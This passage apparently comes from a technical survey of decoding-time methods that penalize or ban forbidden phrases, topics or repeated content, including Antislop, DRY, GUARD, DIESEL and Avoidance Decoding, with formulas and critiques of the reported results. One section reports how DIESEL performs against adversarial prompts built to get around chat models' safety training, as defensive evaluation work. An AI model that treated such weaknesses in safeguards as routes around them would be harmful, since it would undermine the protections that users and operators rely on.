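The opposite mistake is to ban fragments that acceptable words also contain. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which may split into the tokens "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. Banning "atonic" only after "cat", as vLLM does, avoids this, but "cat" is then already in the text and the model has to finish the word some other way. Melcer and colleagues got "unches" for the same reason when they blocked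 "inches".

### Going back once the phrase is complete

Paech and colleagues wanted to rid stories of phrases that language models overuse, such as "voice barely above a whisper". Their sampler lets the model write freely and checks the text after each token. When a listed phrase is complete, the program does the following:

1. It goes back to the position where the phrase began.
2. It multiplies the probability of the phrase's first token by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1.
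3. It discards candidates that are much less likely than the best one, and draws again.
4. If it draws the same token anyway, it lets the phrase stand, which prevents an endless loop.

Multiplying a token's probability by 10^(−10s) is the same as subtracting about 23s from its logit, so s = 1 effectively bans the token and lower values penalize it softly. The sampler can also match patterns with gaps, such as "It's not X, it's Y", which no list of tokens could cover.

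In the example given for the soft version, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. At s = 0.2, the penalty lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about twenty times the value for "Mural". The program discards candidates that are less than a tenth as likely as the best one, so only "Tapestry" remains and the essay can go ahead. At s = 0.4, "Mural" would be about five times as likely as "Tapestry". Whether a requested word survives therefore depends on both s and the model's confidence in that word.

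In tests on 1,000 story prompts with the model Gemma 3 12B, the sampler at full strength removed every listed phrase, even with 8,000 patterns on the list. Writing quality, as rated by GPT-5, was slightly above the unrestricted model's 68 out of 100. Banning the first token of each phrase lowered the score to 28 with the longest list, and the output contained misspellings, repetition and incoherence. That is the crudest form of banning, though, and Paech and colleagues did not test a mask that blocks only the last token of a phrase. At the lower strength of s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the phrases in ordinary writing and allowed them when the prompt required them.

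Backtracking cut throughput by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases, and a list of twenty phrases should slow generation far less, because the program goes back only when a listed phrase appears. The operator also has to hold back any text that might be the start of a listed phrase, or readers will see words disappear from the screen.

Going back to the start of the phrase often isn't far enough. As with the cellar stories, the earlier text may already make a corpse likely, and the model will then describe one in other words. Different wording is enough if the operator listed the phrase because it was a cliché, but not if the operator wanted no bodies in the text.

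### Penalties that grow with the length of the match

Some phrases are objectionable only as a whole. A story that shares three consecutive words with a copyrighted novel is acceptable, but one that shares thirty is a problem. The penalty for matching such phrases should start small and grow as the match gets longer.

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", has this property. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, designed it to stop models from getting stuck in loops. At each step, the program looks for earlier places in the text where the last n tokens also occurred. If candidate v came next on that earlier occasion, choosing it now would extend the repetition, so the program changes its logit to

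z′(v) = z(v) − λ·β^(n−L) if n ≥ L,

where n is the length of the longest such match. Shorter matches go unpenalized. The tuned values were λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2.

After a match of three tokens, the penalty is 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4, which cuts the candidate's odds against the unpenalized tokens to 25% of their former value. After a match of eight tokens, the penalty is 0.8 × 1.75⁶ = 23.0, which cuts the odds to about one ten-billionth of their former value, as strong a reduction as the Antislop sampler's full ban.

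Certain tokens, such as line breaks and colons, interrupt DRY's matching. In structured text, these interruptions lowered the share of steps at which DRY penalized a token required by the format, from 28.4% to 1.2%.

Across three models, DRY reduced the share of steps that extended an earlier run of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. The repetition penalty reduced it to 8.3%. A hard ban on repeating any four-token sequence cut it to 4.3%, but the same kind of ban lowered Llama 3 70B's score on school mathematics problems from 92.1% to 81.2%. The score with DRY was 92.0%.

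These experiments all dealt with a model repeating its own context. DRY could be extended to a supplied list by having the program look for the last n tokens in the forbidden passages instead of in the earlier text. The same formula would apply, but the tuned values may not carry over. With L = 2, the second token of a two-token phrase gets no penalty, because only one token of the phrase comes before it. Short phrases therefore need a ban or a different setting. DRY also compares tokens, so it would miss a phrase split into tokens in an unusual way.

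Changing a word resets the count of consecutive matching tokens. A text that copies four of every five tokens from a forbidden passage therefore never incurs a penalty above 1.4 on a copied token, however long the text is. Weidmann and colleagues say that DRY covers only exact repetition, which was enough for stopping loops because loops are usually exact. Someone protecting a novel would need a second check on the total overlap.

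### GUARD: string matching with a comparison of single words

*GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines string matching with a simple measure of meaning. Its purpose is "unlearning", or making a model behave as if it had never seen certain texts in training. It works in three stages, without changing the model's weights.

The first is a gate that uses a small classifier to check whether the prompt is related to the forbidden material. The program averages the language model's hidden states for the prompt from the second-to-last layer and passes the result to the classifier. If the classifier labels the prompt as unrelated, the model answers as usual.

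If the gate opens, the program uses Sentence-BERT, a sentence-embedding model, to find the question-and-answer pair in the forbidden material that is closest to the prompt. In the main experiments, ChatGPT-4o-mini then listed the phrases in the stored answer that reveal the forbidden information. For the question "What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?", the stored answer is that he is a civil engineer, so the list might contain just "civil engineer".

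The last stage is beam search with seven partial texts in progress. The program extends each with likely tokens and gives every extension a cost:

C = −log p(v) + P_string + P_meaning

The decoder keeps the extensions with the lowest costs. Adding a penalty to an extension's cost is equivalent to the usual subtraction from its log-probability, and an infinite penalty removes the extension.

For P_string, the program stores the forbidden phrases in a trie, a tree in which phrases with the same beginning share a branch. This lets it check the end of the text against all the phrases at once. For P_meaning, it takes the last word of the text and calculates the cosine similarity between its Sentence-BERT embedding and that of each forbidden phrase. The penalty is infinite if the highest similarity is 0.5 or more, and proportional to the similarity otherwise. The program could therefore ban "engineering"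 even though it isn't on the list.

The printed formula for P_string conflicts with the surrounding text. The formula gives a complete match an infinite penalty, a partial match shorter than a threshold β a penalty proportional to its length, and everything else zero. Deng and colleagues set β to 1, so a partial match of one token or more gets no penalty. But they write that with this setting "any nonzero match incurs an infinite penalty". If "civil engineer" is forbidden, the formula lets the model write "civil" and blocks only "engineer" after it, while the rule described in the text blocks "civil" too, which also rules out "civil servant" and "civil war". The difference is limited because most of their forbidden phrases were one or two tokens long, but anyone reimplementing GUARD for longer phrases has to choose between the two versions, and the formula blocks less harmless text.

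Comparing single words ignores context, so "bank" gets the same embedding in a story about rivers as in one about robbery. The last word may also be unfinished, and the embedding of "cat" doesn't reflect the meaning of "catatonic". Since the cut-off is absolute, a harmless word that mistakenly scores 0.51 is ruled out entirely.

### What GUARD achieved on invented authors

The first experiment used TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. Deng and colleagues trained models on the full set and then tried to suppress 1% of it. For comparison, they trained other models without that 1%. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how the two kinds of model rate true and false answers. A value near zero means their ratings are easy to tell apart.

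With Llama 2 7B, forget quality was 0.0000045 before suppression and 0.1649 with GUARD. The best competing method, which retrains the model, reached 0.0541. A p-value of 0.1649 means that the test detected no clear difference between GUARD's output and that of a model never trained on the forbidden material. This doesn't show that there is no difference, especially with so few questions. When the forbidden share rose to 5% and 10%, GUARD's forget quality fell to 0.00002 and 0.0000006. Part of this drop comes from the larger sample, which makes the same difference easier to detect. Still, the test did detect a difference on the larger sets.

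Removing parts of the system one at a time shows what each contributes. The last column gives the overlap between the model's answers and the forbidden ones, from 0 to 1. The target is the overlap measured for the model trained without the material, rather than zero.

| Version, with Llama 2 7B | Forget quality | Overlap with forbidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the material | 1.0 | 0.408 |
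| GUARD in full | 0.1649 | 0.391 |
| Without the trie | 0.0541 | 0.424 |
| Without the comparison of meaning | 0.0030 | 0.497 |
| In full, forbidding every word of the answer | 0.1649 | 0.018 |

Comparing meanings matters more than the trie. One likely reason is that the comparison also catches some of the exact matches that the trie would catch, since a one-word phrase has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself. With string matching alone, the model can still give the same answer in slightly different words.

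In the last row, forbidding every word of the stored answer left forget quality unchanged, but the overlap fell almost to zero. A model never trained on text about Hsiao Yun-Hwa would still begin its answer with "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is", and most of those words are in the forbidden answer too. A model that can't use them has to write something strange. An operator who relied on forget quality alone would miss this damage.

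The other settings also had a large effect. With a different model, OPT-2.7B, raising the similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, which let too many related words through, lowered forget quality from 0.4045 to 0.0970. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 kept forget quality at 0.4045 but cut the overlap from 0.426 to 0.219, about half the target. Reducing the beam from seven texts to three lowered forget quality to 0.1649, presumably because fewer alternatives were left after pruning.

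In the sample answers, a made-up fact can take the place of a suppressed one. When asked about the father's profession, the model with GUARD answered that he was unemployed. The model trained without the material also made up an answer, that he was a respected teacher, so GUARD's answer counts as a success by the standard of the test. The people in TOFU are fictional, but with a real person, the operator would have replaced a true statement with a false one. A refusal would be better in that case.

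### News articles and a novel

MUSE-News tests suppression on BBC articles. One score measures how closely the model's continuation of an article's opening matches the original text, and another measures how well the model answers questions about the articles. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Llama 2 7B | Verbatim recall | Knowledge of forbidden articles | Knowledge of other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
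| Before suppression | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| With GUARD | 4.3 | 4.9 | 55.2 |

The benchmark counts any score at or below the retrained model's as a pass, so GUARD passes easily. But the retrained model, which was never trained on the articles, scored 33.1 on questions about them because it could guess some answers and had learned others from elsewhere. GUARD's 4.9 is far lower than a lack of training on the articles would explain, which suggests over-suppression. The likely cause is the list of forbidden phrases, which for this test Deng and colleagues built from all the words of each original answer, or the first half of them. That may be acceptable if the aim is only to stop copying, but not if the model should still be able to discuss the news.

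For the first Harry Potter novel, each method was scored by the gap between its overlap with the book and that of a model without special training on it. With Llama 2 7B, GUARD reduced the gap from 3.66 to 0.14, while the next best method reached 0.20. A small gap is a better target than low overlap because it also counts suppressing too much as an error.

### The gate and the unchanged scores

Deng and colleagues report that GUARD causes no loss of general ability. On TOFU, Llama 2 7B has a utility of 0.6239 both with and without GUARD. The scores have to match because the general questions don't trigger the gate, so the original model answers them with no penalty. Replacing every forbidden answer with "I'm not sure" also left utility at 0.6239.

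These figures therefore measure the gate. The penalty affects an answer only when the gate is open, and the evidence for its effect is the strange overlap scores above. The gate performed well, wrongly opening for at most 0.57% of general questions, although these came from the same four question sets that supplied some of its training examples. An operator should also test harmless questions close to the forbidden subject, such as one about a different civil engineer, because mistakes are more likely there.

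A gate is worth copying for any penalty on text that comes up only with certain prompts. It suits the story generator less well, because any prompt can lead to a horror story.

### Whether marked content is "never produced"

Deng and colleagues write that discarding every sequence with an infinite penalty "ensures that sensitive content marked for unlearning is never produced", but this is true only if every earlier stage works.

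The gate missed none of the original TOFU questions, but it missed 2.6% of the reworded ones in the 1% set and up to 4.3% of adversarial ones in the 10% set. The model answers missed questions with no penalty. When the gate opens, the program has to find the right stored answer, which it did for 94.6% of reworded questions. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 8% of reworded questions get either no list of forbidden phrases or the wrong one. Re-ranking the search results with a second model raised retrieval accuracy to 97.4%, which would lower the total to about 5%.

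The extracted phrases then have to cover everything that gives the answer away. "Civil engineer" does not cover "he designs bridges for a living". No word in that sentence is on the list, and whether "designs" or "bridges" comes within 0.5 of "civil engineer" depends on the embedding model.

String matching guarantees only that the exact phrases on the list will not appear, and only if the gate opens, the search finds the right answer and the program checks decoded text. The program also needs a rule for when it has pruned every candidate, such as returning a fixed refusal, because falling back to the unpenalized model would remove the guarantee.

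## Avoiding described topics by comparing sentence embeddings

No list of phrases can cover every way of writing about a subject. An operator can instead describe the subject in a few words and have the program compare the meaning of the text with that description. GUARD compares only the last word. DIESEL, which Ganon and colleagues built to keep chatbots from giving harmful answers, embeds the whole response so far. It needs no training, and it takes ordinary phrases such as "violence and violent crimes" as descriptions of what to avoid.

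### How DIESEL chooses a token

The program embeds each description once, before the response begins. At every position, it then does the following:

1. It takes the five most probable next tokens.
2. It appends each one to the response so far, leaving out the user's prompt, and embeds the five resulting texts. The embedding model has about 24 million parameters, or 0.34% of the size of a 7-billion-parameter language model.
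3. It gives each candidate a safety score, γ(v) = 1 − s(v), where s(v) is the highest cosine similarity between the text and any description.
4. If even the best safety score is below 0.6, it stops and returns a fixed refusal. This is the halting rule.
5. Otherwise, it chooses the candidate with the highest value of P(v) + α·d·γ(v), where P(v) is the model's probability, α is 15, and d is the gap between the highest and lowest safety scores among the five.

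Since γ is 1 − s, step 5 is equivalent to subtracting α·d·s(v) from each probability. DIESEL therefore penalizes probabilities, as contrastive search does, whereas the exponential rule penalizes logits. Its penalty strength, α·d, changes at every decoding step. If all five candidates are about equally close to the descriptions, d is small and the model's own probabilities determine the next token.

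Leaving the prompt out of the comparison keeps a question about a forbidden subject from counting against a harmless answer. But a reply such as "Yes, that would work" does not resemble any subject on the list, even when the question was about one of them.

### How large a gap in probability the penalty can overturn

Suppose candidate a is more probable and candidate b is safer. DIESEL prefers b when

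P(a) − P(b) < α·d·(γ(b) − γ(a)).

The difference in brackets can't be larger than d, because d is the widest gap among the five candidates. The penalty can therefore overturn a probability gap of at most α·d²:

| d | Largest gap overturned, with α = 15 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0375 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 |

Above d = 0.26, the limit exceeds 1, so a safe enough candidate can be chosen over any other. Below d = 0.05, the penalty changes the choice only when candidates are nearly tied.

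The trunk story shows both extremes. The table uses the four candidates from the first section, once with the original similarities and once with invented similarities that are closer together.

| Candidate | Probability | s(v), wide gaps | Final score | s(v), narrow gaps | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corpse | 0.47 | 0.62 | 2.98 | 0.36 | 1.24 |
| letter | 0.29 | 0.31 | 4.84 | 0.30 | 1.13 |
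| lantern | 0.17 | 0.35 | 4.46 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| kitten | 0.06 | 0.18 | 5.47 | 0.28 | 0.92 |

With the wide gaps, d is 0.44 and DIESEL picks "kitten", the least probable candidate. With the narrow gaps, d is 0.08 and DIESEL picks "corpse", as greedy decoding would.

With this formula, a third candidate can change the order of the other two. Suppose a has a probability of 0.50 and a safety score of 0.60, while b has 0.40 and 0.65. If the other candidates' safety scores lie between these two, d is 0.05 and a ranks above b. Adding an improbable candidate with a safety score of 0.50 raises d to 0.15, which puts b above a. Under the exponential rule, the odds between two tokens depend only on those two tokens.

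### Why the effect may weaken in long responses

Adding one token changes the embedding of a five-word response much more than that of a page of text. Sample code in Mixedbread's *mxbai embed mini v1*, a page from the maker of DIESEL's embedding model, sets the model to average the vectors of all the tokens in a text, so the newest of n tokens has a weight of 1/n. The other vectors also shift slightly when a token is added, but d should still be roughly inversely proportional to the text's length.

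This is an inference from the formula and the averaging, as Ganon and colleagues did not measure d at different lengths. If it is right, the limit α·d² is inversely proportional to the square of the length. A d of 0.2 after 20 tokens would fall to 0.05 after 80, and the largest gap the penalty could overturn would fall from 0.60 to less than 0.04.

In the first version of their paper, from 2024, Ganon and colleagues acknowledged that the embedding model judges similarity less accurately as the response grows, but said the harm is limited because later tokens tend to follow the direction set by the first ones. That is plausible for a chatbot that either refuses or complies in its first sentence, but less reassuring for a story, where the first dead body might not appear until the third page. An operator could try embedding only the last sentence or two, which would keep d from shrinking but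 lose some of the context.

### Results with adversarial prompts

Ganon and colleagues tested DIESEL on three chat models, using four kinds of prompt designed to get around the models' safety training. The table gives the share of responses that Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe content, labelled unsafe. The "hardest" kind of prompt is the one the competing defences handled worst, with at least 78% of responses still unsafe.

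| Model | Hardest kind, no defence | Hardest kind, DIESEL | Other three kinds, no defence | Other three kinds, DIESEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 93% | 22% | 5–61% | 2–19% |
| Mistral | 88% | 24% | 44–93% | 12–20% |
| Vicuna | 91% | 35% | 54–90% | 19–40% |

These are large reductions, but between 22% and 35% of responses to the hardest prompts were still unsafe, as were 40% of Vicuna's responses to one of the other kinds of prompt.

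Using Llama Guard as the judge may make DIESEL look more effective than it is, because Llama Guard's categories come from a public list of hazards that DIESEL's descriptions also include, almost word for word. Both DIESEL's penalty and Llama Guard could miss harmful text that fits none of these categories. Human readers or a classifier built on different categories would provide a more independent test.

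DIESEL had less of an advantage with ordinary harmful requests. Ganon and colleagues tested this on versions of the three models without safety training, all of which gave unsafe answers to every request in the five categories reported. DIESEL reduced the share of unsafe answers to between 19% and 61%, depending on the model and category. Adding one example of a refused request to the prompt worked better in 9 of the 15 combinations of model and category, but it left 84% to 92% of responses unsafe under the hardest adversarial prompts. DIESEL's advantage over this simpler method is therefore mostly against users who are trying to defeat the safeguards.

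### Costs in quality and time

Scores on general-knowledge, reading and truthfulness tests changed by at most two percentage points. Two of these tests had only 50 questions each, so two points on those tests is a single question, and a penalty has few chances to harm short factual answers. The loss was clearer on a benchmark that rates longer responses on a five-point scale, where average quality fell by 4.8% with Mistral, 7.2% with Llama 3 and 8.3% with Vicuna.

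Some scores fell by more than the averages did. Vicuna's scores fell by 17% for depth and 15% for helpfulness, while its factuality score hardly changed. The text still reads well and is mostly accurate, but it gives the user less useful information.

With DIESEL, generation took 1.34 to 1.46 times as long as normal on the three models. RAIN, a method in which the language model explores several continuations and grades their safety itself, took 9 to 23 times as long. DIESEL's embedding model stays the same size regardless of the language model, so the relative delay shrinks as the language model grows, from 63% with a 1-billion-parameter model to 3% with a 33-billion-parameter one.

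### What reranking achieves and what halting achieves

DIESEL combines reranking, which steers the response towards something else, with halting, which replaces it with a refusal. The main results don't separate the effects of the two mechanisms, but some of the other experiments help to do so.

Ganon and colleagues varied the number of candidates from 1 to 20 and found that this had minimal impact on the share of unsafe responses. With only one candidate, there is nothing to rerank, so DIESEL becomes greedy decoding with a halting rule. If the result holds with one candidate, halting must account for most of the improvement in that test, though greedy decoding may also contribute, since the undefended models sampled their tokens.

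The experiment with α suggests the opposite, since raising α from 5 to 15 reduced unsafe responses and α affects only the reranking. The two findings are hard to reconcile because using one candidate should give the same result as setting α to zero. The paper doesn't test the system with each mechanism switched off in turn, which would settle the question.

The 2024 version had no halting rule, so its results come from reranking alone. Both versions faced one of the same kinds of adversarial prompt:

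| Model | Reduction with reranking only, 2024 | Reduction with reranking and halting, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 28% | 69% |
| Vicuna | 22% | 56% |

The comparison is rough because the 2024 column counts responses that a GPT-4o judge gave the worst of five ratings, while the 2025 column counts every response Llama Guard labelled unsafe. The embedding models also differed.

The reranking formula also changed, and the older one gave similarity more weight. It scored candidates by (1 − α)·P(v) + α·γ(v), with α = 0.98 and γ(v) equal to half of 1 − s(v). Dividing by 0.02 gives P(v) + 24.5·(1 − s(v)), so a similarity gap of just 0.041 could overturn any gap in probability. In the trunk example with narrow gaps, the older formula would rank "kitten" first, while the newer one ranks "corpse" first. If the stronger reranking achieved only the smaller reductions, the halting rule probably accounts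 for much of the larger ones.

The stronger formula also did more damage. The share of truthful answers from Llama 3 fell from 60% to 51%. In one sample response, a request for help with hacking led to a rambling summary of a *Star Trek* episode. The judge was instructed to give nonsense and irrelevant answers the safest rating, so some of the measured improvement may have come from degenerate output.

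In the samples from the 2025 version, reranking works well in some cases and poorly in others. When a user asked Vicuna for instructions for building a bomb, the response began as instructions for building a time machine. In another sample, a speech stopped mid-word, after "hat". In a third, the harmful response began exactly as it would have without DIESEL.

### Setting the halting rule

With a cut-off of 0.6, the program refuses when every candidate has a similarity above 0.4 to some description. Ganon and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 0.8. Higher cut-offs made the responses safer, but above 0.6 the program refused so often that its benchmark scores dropped significantly.

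The right value depends on the embedding model. Cao (2025) found in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that E5 models gave similarities between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs of sentences that people had rated very dissimilar. With similarities like these, no safety score could exceed 0.4, and DIESEL would refuse every request.

DIESEL can't take back tokens, and the stopping rule partly makes up for this. Stopping prevents the text from getting worse, but Ganon and colleagues acknowledge that it also cuts off borderline responses that could still have continued safely. The refusal is supposed to replace the whole response, so the program has to hold the text back until the response is complete, or the user will already have read the beginning.

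A refusal is a poor result for the story generator. Erasing and rewriting the last sentence, as the methods that revise earlier tokens do, would be a better response to the same signal.

### Writing the descriptions

The wording of the descriptions had a large effect. Ganon and colleagues rewrote two lists of hazards in several ways and tested each version against the hardest adversarial prompts:

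| Descriptions | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| 5 broad titles, such as "Criminal Activities" | 74% |
| 14 narrower titles, such as "Violent Crimes" | 74% |
| 5 titles with full descriptions | 66% |
| 14 titles with full descriptions | 55% |
| The 5 descriptions split into 36 short phrases | 42% |
| The 14 descriptions split into 95 short phrases | 32% |

Splitting a description into separate topics probably helps because a sentence embedding is a single vector. The embedding of a description that covers terrorism, kidnapping and cruelty to animals falls somewhere between the three topics, while the embedding of a phrase about kidnapping is close to those of texts about kidnapping. For the story generator, "ghosts", "murder" and "dead bodies" should therefore work better as three negative examples than combined into one.

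A longer list of descriptions also makes the system stricter. The similarity score is the highest over all the descriptions, so adding one can raise a text's score but never lower it. The halting rule therefore applies more often, including to harmless text. Ganon and colleagues argue that the list can grow without loss, because truthfulness scores stayed at 36% to 37% whichever list they used. But the truthfulness questions are about general misconceptions, and few of them come close to the forbidden subjects. Counting refusals on harmless prompts about neighbouring subjects would be a better test of a longer list.

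### Other languages and horror stories

Ganon and colleagues also tested harmful prompts in Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish. DIESEL reduced unsafe responses in all six languages, whether the descriptions were in English or in the language of the prompt. Descriptions in the prompt's language often worked better, but English ones sometimes worked as well or better.

This is surprising, because Mixedbread's *Every Byte Matters* (2024) describes the embedding model as an English model. Ganon and colleagues suggest that English descriptions have more reliable embeddings. Alternatively, the model may give foreign text unhelpful embeddings, causing the halting rule to block much of it regardless of content. The test can't distinguish these explanations because all the prompts were harmful, but adding harmless prompts in the same languages would make that possible.

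In the horror-story test, DIESEL used 19 single words as negative examples, including "blood", "ghost", "fear" and "dark", and made 38% of stories milder. Ganon and colleagues do not say how many of the other 62% were unchanged and how many were more frightening, so the net effect could be smaller than 38%.

In 2024, they had asked for summaries of horror films and found less horror in 82% of those written with the penalty. The judging model had to choose which of two summaries, one written with the penalty and one without, was more horrific, so a penalty with no effect would have scored about 50%. The older formula was stronger, which may explain some of the difference between the two results, but summarizing a plot is also a different task from inventing one.

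### Negation and stance

Sentence embeddings capture what a text is about much better than what it asserts. Cao compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. Cao also examined pairs from a larger set that people had rated as roughly equivalent (0.6 to 0.8 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1). On average, the models placed a sentence closer to its own negation than to its partner in 52% of these cases.

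The same problem affects stance, meaning whether a text supports or opposes something. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compares other sentences with "Global warming is real", using a widely used embedding model. "Global warming is a hoax" had a similarity of 0.81, and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" had a similarity of only 0.78.

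Sentence embeddings can rate opposite sentences as similar, partly because reversing a sentence usually takes a word or two, while a paraphrase may replace nearly all of them. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a program that was supposed to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed its meaning, and found that it caught none of 56 harmful changes. When "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", the similarity was 0.96. Long sentences make the problem worse. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about research grants had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

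DIESEL can therefore penalize text condemning violence about as much as text promoting it. Some of its descriptions specify a stance, such as "enabling, encouraging, or endorsing" violent crime, but those verbs probably have little influence on the embedding. The short phrases that worked best, such as "denial of service attacks", specify no stance. DIESEL is best understood as a topic detector, so it is likely to penalize a leaflet on preventing suicide or a history of terrorism.

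This matters less for the story generator, because a sentence like "There is no ghost in the attic" still belongs in a ghost story. But the operator should avoid negatives in the descriptions. "Stories that are not cheerful" would have an embedding close to that of cheerful stories, so the penalty would suppress the cheerful ones.

Retraining the embedding model helps with negation but can make retrieval worse. Truong and colleagues trained theirs on sentences paired with negated and hedged versions, which lowered the similarity between "real" and "hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39. Its average score on general tasks fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but its score for retrieving relevant documents fell from 43.1 to 35.8. That drop matters because retrieval and topic penalties both depend on recognizing subjects. Cao instead keeps the model unchanged and gives more weight to the embedding coordinates that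 best separate negations from paraphrases. The program can use the reweighted vectors where negation matters and the original ones elsewhere.

Choosing a better embedding model may also help. Frias tested nine configurations on pairs in which reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original. The best two ranked the paraphrase closer to the original than the reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons, though the test sets had only ten pairs of each type. Putting one of the better models into the audited program did not fix the program. A method that also considered shared wording scored 75% on the project's own test texts, but 53% on texts from a separate writing session, where guessing would score 50%. An operator who needs to distinguish stances should therefore test the penalty on matched pairs that someone else wrote.

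Misinformation is harder still to detect this way because it can be about any subject. DIESEL's list includes "Misinformation", "Fake News" and "Lies", but the embedding of a false claim about a vaccine is close to that of a true claim about the same vaccine and far from that of the word "misinformation". An article on how to recognize fake news would probably score higher than a fake news story. Ganon and colleagues acknowledge that DIESEL may miss subtly misleading text, and that detecting it often requires checking facts against outside sources. An operator can list specific false claims already in circulation, but the penalty will then also apply to text that corrects them.

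## Avoiding resemblance to earlier outputs

When a program writes many stories from one prompt, each finished story serves as a negative example for the later ones, so nobody has to list phrases or describe topics to avoid. Two stories can share a plot, a setting and a mood without sharing a sentence, so the program has to compare their embedding vectors as well as their words.

### Contrastive search

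Contrastive search, the 2022 method against repetition, makes this comparison within a single text. Su and Collier show the problem it addresses with continuations of "Kobe Bryant is" by GPT-2-large. With beam search, the model wrote one sentence about Bryant's greatness and then repeated it to the end. With top-p sampling, it soon drifted to other players. Contrastive search is meant to prevent the loop without losing the subject. It takes the k most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest score:

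score(v) = (1 − α)·P(v) − α·max cos(h(v), h(j)), where the maximum runs over every token j already in the text.

Here h(v) is the candidate's hidden state, which the program gets by running the model on the text with v added. Because hidden states depend on context, "the" in a new sentence usually gets a smaller penalty than "the" in a sentence that repeats an earlier one. The standard repetition penalty treats both alike. DRY also distinguishes them, but only by matching exact sequences of tokens.

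Su and Collier used k = 5 and α = 0.6. With these settings, a similarity gap of 0.1 can outweigh a probability gap of up to 0.15. On a 0–100 measure of closeness to human writing, contrastive search scored 87.3, top-p sampling 87.9 and greedy decoding 7.9. Su and Collier also used a larger model, OPT-13B, to measure how predictable each continuation was from its opening. The average log-probability per token was −1.56 for contrastive search and −2.94 for top-p, equivalent to typical token probabilities of 21% and 5%. Contrastive search therefore stayed closer to the subject, but predictability alone is a poor guide, since the loops of greedy decoding scored even higher, at −0.60.

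Contrastive search involves no randomness, so the same prompt gives the same story every time. To get a different one, the program also has to compare its candidates with the first story.

### How Avoidance Decoding chooses a token

Avoidance Decoding adds that comparison. Park and colleagues store every story the model has written from a prompt and use the stored stories as negative examples for the next one. The prompt stays the same throughout. At every position, the program does the following:

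1. It takes the k most probable tokens.
2. It runs the model on the text with each candidate added. For each earlier story, it finds the highest cosine similarity between the candidate's hidden state and that of any token in the story. This is the concept-level similarity.
3. It embeds the new text, including the candidate, with Sentence-BERT and compares the result with the embedding of each earlier story. This is the narrative-level similarity.
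4. It mixes the two for each story, as γ × concept + (1 − γ) × narrative, and keeps the highest result as s(v).
5. It picks the candidate with the highest value of (1 − α)·P(v) − α·β·s(v), with β set to 2.

The penalty strength λ is α·β in this formula, and it changes from token to token.

Both k and α depend on how uncertain the model is. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for conversations and gives the calculation in full. The program measures the entropy of the token probabilities, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens, and compares it with the median entropy of earlier steps. If the two are equal, α is 0.5. If the model is less certain than usual, α rises and the program considers more candidates, up to 15 in this version. The penalty is therefore stronger when the model has many acceptable continuations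 than when one token is clearly right.

Suppose the prompt for the story generator ends "Mara lifted the lid of the trunk and found a", and the program is choosing the first new token. In one earlier story Mara found a corpse, and in the other a letter. The first token has no earlier steps to compare with, so α is 0.5 and the penalty is 1 × s(v). The concept-level similarity has nearly all the weight here, so γ is about 1. The similarities in the table are invented, and each is the similarity to the closer of the two stories.

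| Candidate | Probability | Concept similarity | Narrative similarity | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corpse | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| letter | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.21 | −0.86 |
| lantern | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.20 | −0.68 |
| kitten | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.18 | −0.72 |

"Lantern" scores 0.5 × 0.17 − 0.76 = −0.68, the highest of the four, so Mara finds a lantern. "Corpse" and "letter" have a concept similarity of exactly 1 because the same token after the same text always has the same hidden state, which is why Park and colleagues keep the prompt unchanged. Once two stories have diverged, the same word has different hidden states in each, so the match is only approximate.

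At the start, the narrative similarities are low and nearly equal because a single word has little in common with a whole story, so Park and colleagues rely on the concept-level penalty. They give the narrative-level penalty more weight later because the concept-level penalty pushes the model away from natural word choices, which can make a longer text incoherent.

### A reversed sign in the weight formula

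The weight formula that Park and colleagues print does the opposite of what they describe:

γ = δ + (1 − δ)·sigmoid(t − T₀)

The sigmoid function rises from 0 to 1, t is the position of the token, T₀ is 25 and δ is 0.5. By this formula, the concept-level similarity has a weight of 0.5 at the start and 1 after about 30 tokens. Yet Park and colleagues write that it should dominate early and then give way, and they repeat this order in the abstract of the version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025.

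The value of γ affects the output. If γ were 0.5 for the first token, "corpse" would score −0.38 and "lantern" −0.40, so the decoder would select "corpse" and repeat Mara's earlier discovery.

The reported results fit the description better than the printed formula. Raising T₀ from 5 to 100 tended to increase both diversity and degeneration. The concept-level penalty used alone also increases both, so a larger T₀ seems to have kept that penalty dominant for longer. Under the printed formula, a larger T₀ would have made it dominant later. The printed formula would also apply only the concept-level penalty to about 170 of the 200 tokens in each story, which makes it hard to explain why the full method produced much less degeneration than that penalty alone.

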